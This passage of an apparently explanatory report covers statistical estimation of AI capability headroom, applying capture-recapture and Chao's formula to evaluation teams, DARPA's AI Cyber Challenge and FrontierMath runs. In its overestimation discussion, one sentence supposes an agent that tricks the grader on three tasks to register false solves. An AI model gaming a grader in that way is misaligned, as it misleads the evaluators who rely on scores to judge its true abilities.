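The overlap between teams gives an estimate of how many solvable tasks all of them missed. Suppose Team A solves 18 tasks and Team B solves 15, with 12 in common. The union is 18 + 15 − 12 = 21. Team B solved 12 of Team A's 18 tasks, or two thirds. If Team B had the same chance with every solvable task, its 15 solves are also two thirds of the total, so the total is

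18 × 15 / 12 = 22.5

That leaves about 1.5 solvable tasks that neither team solved. Ecologists call this method capture-recapture, because they mark the animals they catch, release them, and check how many in a second catch have the mark. For GPT-5 Pro's two runs, the method gives an estimate of 6 × 6 / 4 = 9 solvable problems, one more than the two runs solved between them.

For several teams, ecologists' usual formula comes from the statistician Anne Chao:

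N = U + ((t − 1) / t) × f₁² / (2f₂)

Here N is the estimated number of solvable tasks, U is the number that at least one team solved, t is the number of teams, f₁ is the number of tasks that exactly one team solved, and f₂ is the number that exactly two teams solved. If five teams together solve 30 tasks, eight of them solved by only one team and six by exactly two, the estimate is 30 + 0.8 × 64 / 12, or about 34. If many tasks have only one solver, there are probably other solvable tasks that no team solved, but few are likely to remain if nearly every solved task has several solvers.

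### Why these estimates are usually too low

Both formulas work best if all solvable tasks are equally hard, but teams tend to find the same tasks easy. Suppose a model could solve 30 tasks with the best elicitation, and each team has a 90% chance of solving each of 15 tasks and a 10% chance of solving each of the other 15. On average, two teams solve 15 tasks each and have 12.3 in common. Capture-recapture then gives 15 × 15 / 12.3, or about 18, although the true number is 30. The estimate is too low because the teams overlap almost entirely on easy tasks, which makes it seem that they have found nearly everything.

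More teams help in this case. With five, Chao's formula would give about 29, because most tasks solved by only one or two teams would be hard. But tasks that need a tool no team has provided will never appear in the overlap, however many similar teams take part.

*Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015) found the same weakness in simulations. Chao-type estimators matched the true total when every item was equally likely to turn up, but did worse than newer methods when some items were rarer than others.

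DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge allows a test on real data because the number of planted flaws, 63, is known. Plain fuzzing found 34 of them and the finalists found 54, with 32 found by both. Treating fuzzing and the finalists as two teams gives an estimated total of 34 × 54 / 32, or about 57. Together they found 56, so the estimate implies that one or two flaws remained, when seven actually did.

Zhang and colleagues explain some of these misses. One program that reads PDF files contained several flaws that made it hang or run out of memory. The hangs produced almost identical reports, so software that removes duplicates treated different flaws as one. A flaw near the surface also kept stopping the fuzzer before it could reach the deeper ones. No finalist tried repairing that flaw during the search so that the fuzzer could continue, an option they all seem to have overlooked. Two other missed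 flaws required several steps of encryption or similar calculation, where a language model's errors add up. Nobody knows how many of the seven missed flaws the models of 2025 could have found, so the total they could have found is between 56 and 63.

Capture-recapture can also overestimate. If Team A works mostly on web challenges and Team B mostly on cryptography, they may have only two solved tasks in common, and the formula would give 18 × 15 / 2 = 135 even if the contest had 60 tasks. False successes also inflate the estimate. An agent that tricks the grader on three tasks may be the only one to "solve" them, which raises f₁, and Chao's formula squares f₁.

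### Repeated sampling from one model

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to language models, though mostly to repeated samples from one set-up rather than to rival teams. In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) asked models 30,000 times to name 20 mathematical theorems and checked the names against reference sites. They used the theorems that appeared only a few times to estimate how many more would appear with 100 times as many further queries. GPT-3.5 Turbo named more theorems than GPT-4o (868 to 702), but its estimated total was lower (1,064 to 1,189).

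These totals describe what the same prompt would eventually produce. Asking for theorems one field at a time might produce many that that prompt never would, so the method measures the headroom from more attempts but not from better elicitation.

Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, come closer to measuring the second kind. They break prompts into small pieces of advice that change a model's behaviour, such as "no filler words", and collect them from web searches, a model's own suggestions and another program that improves prompts. They use Chao's formula to estimate how many useful pieces they haven't found. They then fit a curve to the value of the pieces they have found to predict how much the missing ones would add to the score.

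When Spangher and colleagues tested the method on their own data, its predictions eight pieces ahead had a median error of about 0.02. The researchers stress that the result applies only to their search methods, and they can't rule out an undiscovered piece with an unusually large effect. The method also leaves out changes that don't break down into pieces, such as a prompt's tone. It covers only prompts, so it couldn't have predicted Project Naptime's gains from giving a model a debugger.

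They also tried removing some of the three sources, and the scores barely fell. They concluded that either the sources all lead to the same ideas or there is little left to find. Similarly, when teams' scores agree, an organiser can't tell whether the teams had the same ideas or little headroom remains.

### 127 runs on FrontierMath

Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) is the most detailed published count of problems solved by at least one of many AI runs. It covers 290 problems from the three lower tiers. The best single run solved 29% of them, but 127 runs of various models together solved 165, or 57%. The table shows how the combined total grew for the two models with the most systematic data.

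| Number of runs | Problems solved at least once, GPT-5 | Problems solved at least once, ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 80 |
| 2 | 101 | 99 |
| 4 | 114 | 117 |
| 8 | 123 | 130 |
| 16 | 130 | 142 |
| 32 | 134 | Not tested |

Each doubling added less than the one before. Epoch AI extended this pattern and guessed that GPT-5 would never pass 50%. It allowed another 7 points for more runs of these two models and 6 for the rest, which gave a ceiling of 70% for all the models together. Epoch AI describes this part as guesswork.

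Web search seems to have helped more than extra attempts. In 32 runs, GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other group of runs had solved. ChatGPT agent, the only model in the collection that could search the web, solved 14 such problems in 16 runs. The models themselves also differed, so web search may not explain the whole gap.

The published counts provide another test of capture-recapture. The other runs solved 13 problems that neither GPT-5 nor ChatGPT agent had solved, so those two must have solved 152 between them, with 124 in common. The formula gives 142 × 134 / 124, or about 153, which would have suggested that almost no solvable problems remained, even though the other models solved 13 more. Some of those 13 may have been beyond GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent, but the estimate would also be too low if both found the same problems hard.

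Repeated failures don't prove that a problem is out of reach. Epoch AI picked ten problems that no run had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each, all of which failed. But a model that gets each step of a ten-step problem right half the time would solve the whole problem about once in 1,024 attempts, and would need about 709 attempts for an even chance of one success. If all ten problems were like this, all 1,000 attempts would still fail about 38% of the time.

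Some of the apparent ceiling on FrontierMath was due to faulty problems. In October 2025 Epoch AI allowed for errors in 10% of the problems, but according to the technology site Digital Applied (2026), an audit the following June found errors in 42% of all the original problems. Regrading the 2025 answers with the corrected key would show how many of the problems counted as unsolved the models had actually failed.

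### Telling the explanations apart

The same spread can have several causes, and each calls for a different test.

| Scores | Possible cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Close together and near the maximum | The tasks are too easy | Add harder tasks |
| Close together and low | The model lacks the ability | Train it on a few correct examples and see whether it still fails |
| Close together and low | The tasks or the shared software are broken | Have an expert solve the tasks in the same environment |
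| Close together and low | Every team missed the same method | Bring in a team with different tools or access |
| Far apart | Luck | Run every agent several more times |
| Far apart | Some harnesses are broken | Read the failed runs, repair the faults and run again |
| Far apart | The teams used different models | Run every harness with the same model |
| Far apart | Some teams elicited more | Give the best team's method to the others |

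Low scores are most dangerous to misread when all the teams get similar ones, because every formula above then gives a headroom near zero. Teams that relied on prompting alone would have wrongly concluded that Finke and colleagues' most resistant model had little headroom left. If an expert can solve the tasks with the same tools, then the environment works, but the model may still be unable to do them. Training the model on examples is a stronger test, though if its scores stay low, that only shows that those examples didn't help.

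Wide spreads are easier to investigate because at least one team has a method that works. Zhang and colleagues suggest that organisers of contests like DARPA's enter a simple system of their own for comparison. If a team scores below that system, its harness is probably at fault.

Sharing the best team's method with the others then gives some idea of how much headroom remains. Suppose the best team scores 50% and the others score between 20% and 35%. If the others adopt the winning harness, add their own ideas and reach 60%, there were at least 10 points of headroom. If they all stop at 50%, the method may have reached its limit, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would have been before sharing because the teams are no longer independent.

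An organiser deciding whether to pay for another team can use a simpler estimate. If t teams have taken part and f₁ tasks have exactly one solver, another team of the same kind should add about f₁ / t tasks to the union. The earlier example had five teams and eight such tasks, so a sixth team should add about 1.6 tasks. For the six groups of FrontierMath runs, the estimate is 25 / 6, or about four problems, but the groups' actual contributions ranged from none for a group of miscellaneous experiments to 14 for the model with web search. A team that brings a new tool may therefore add several times the average.
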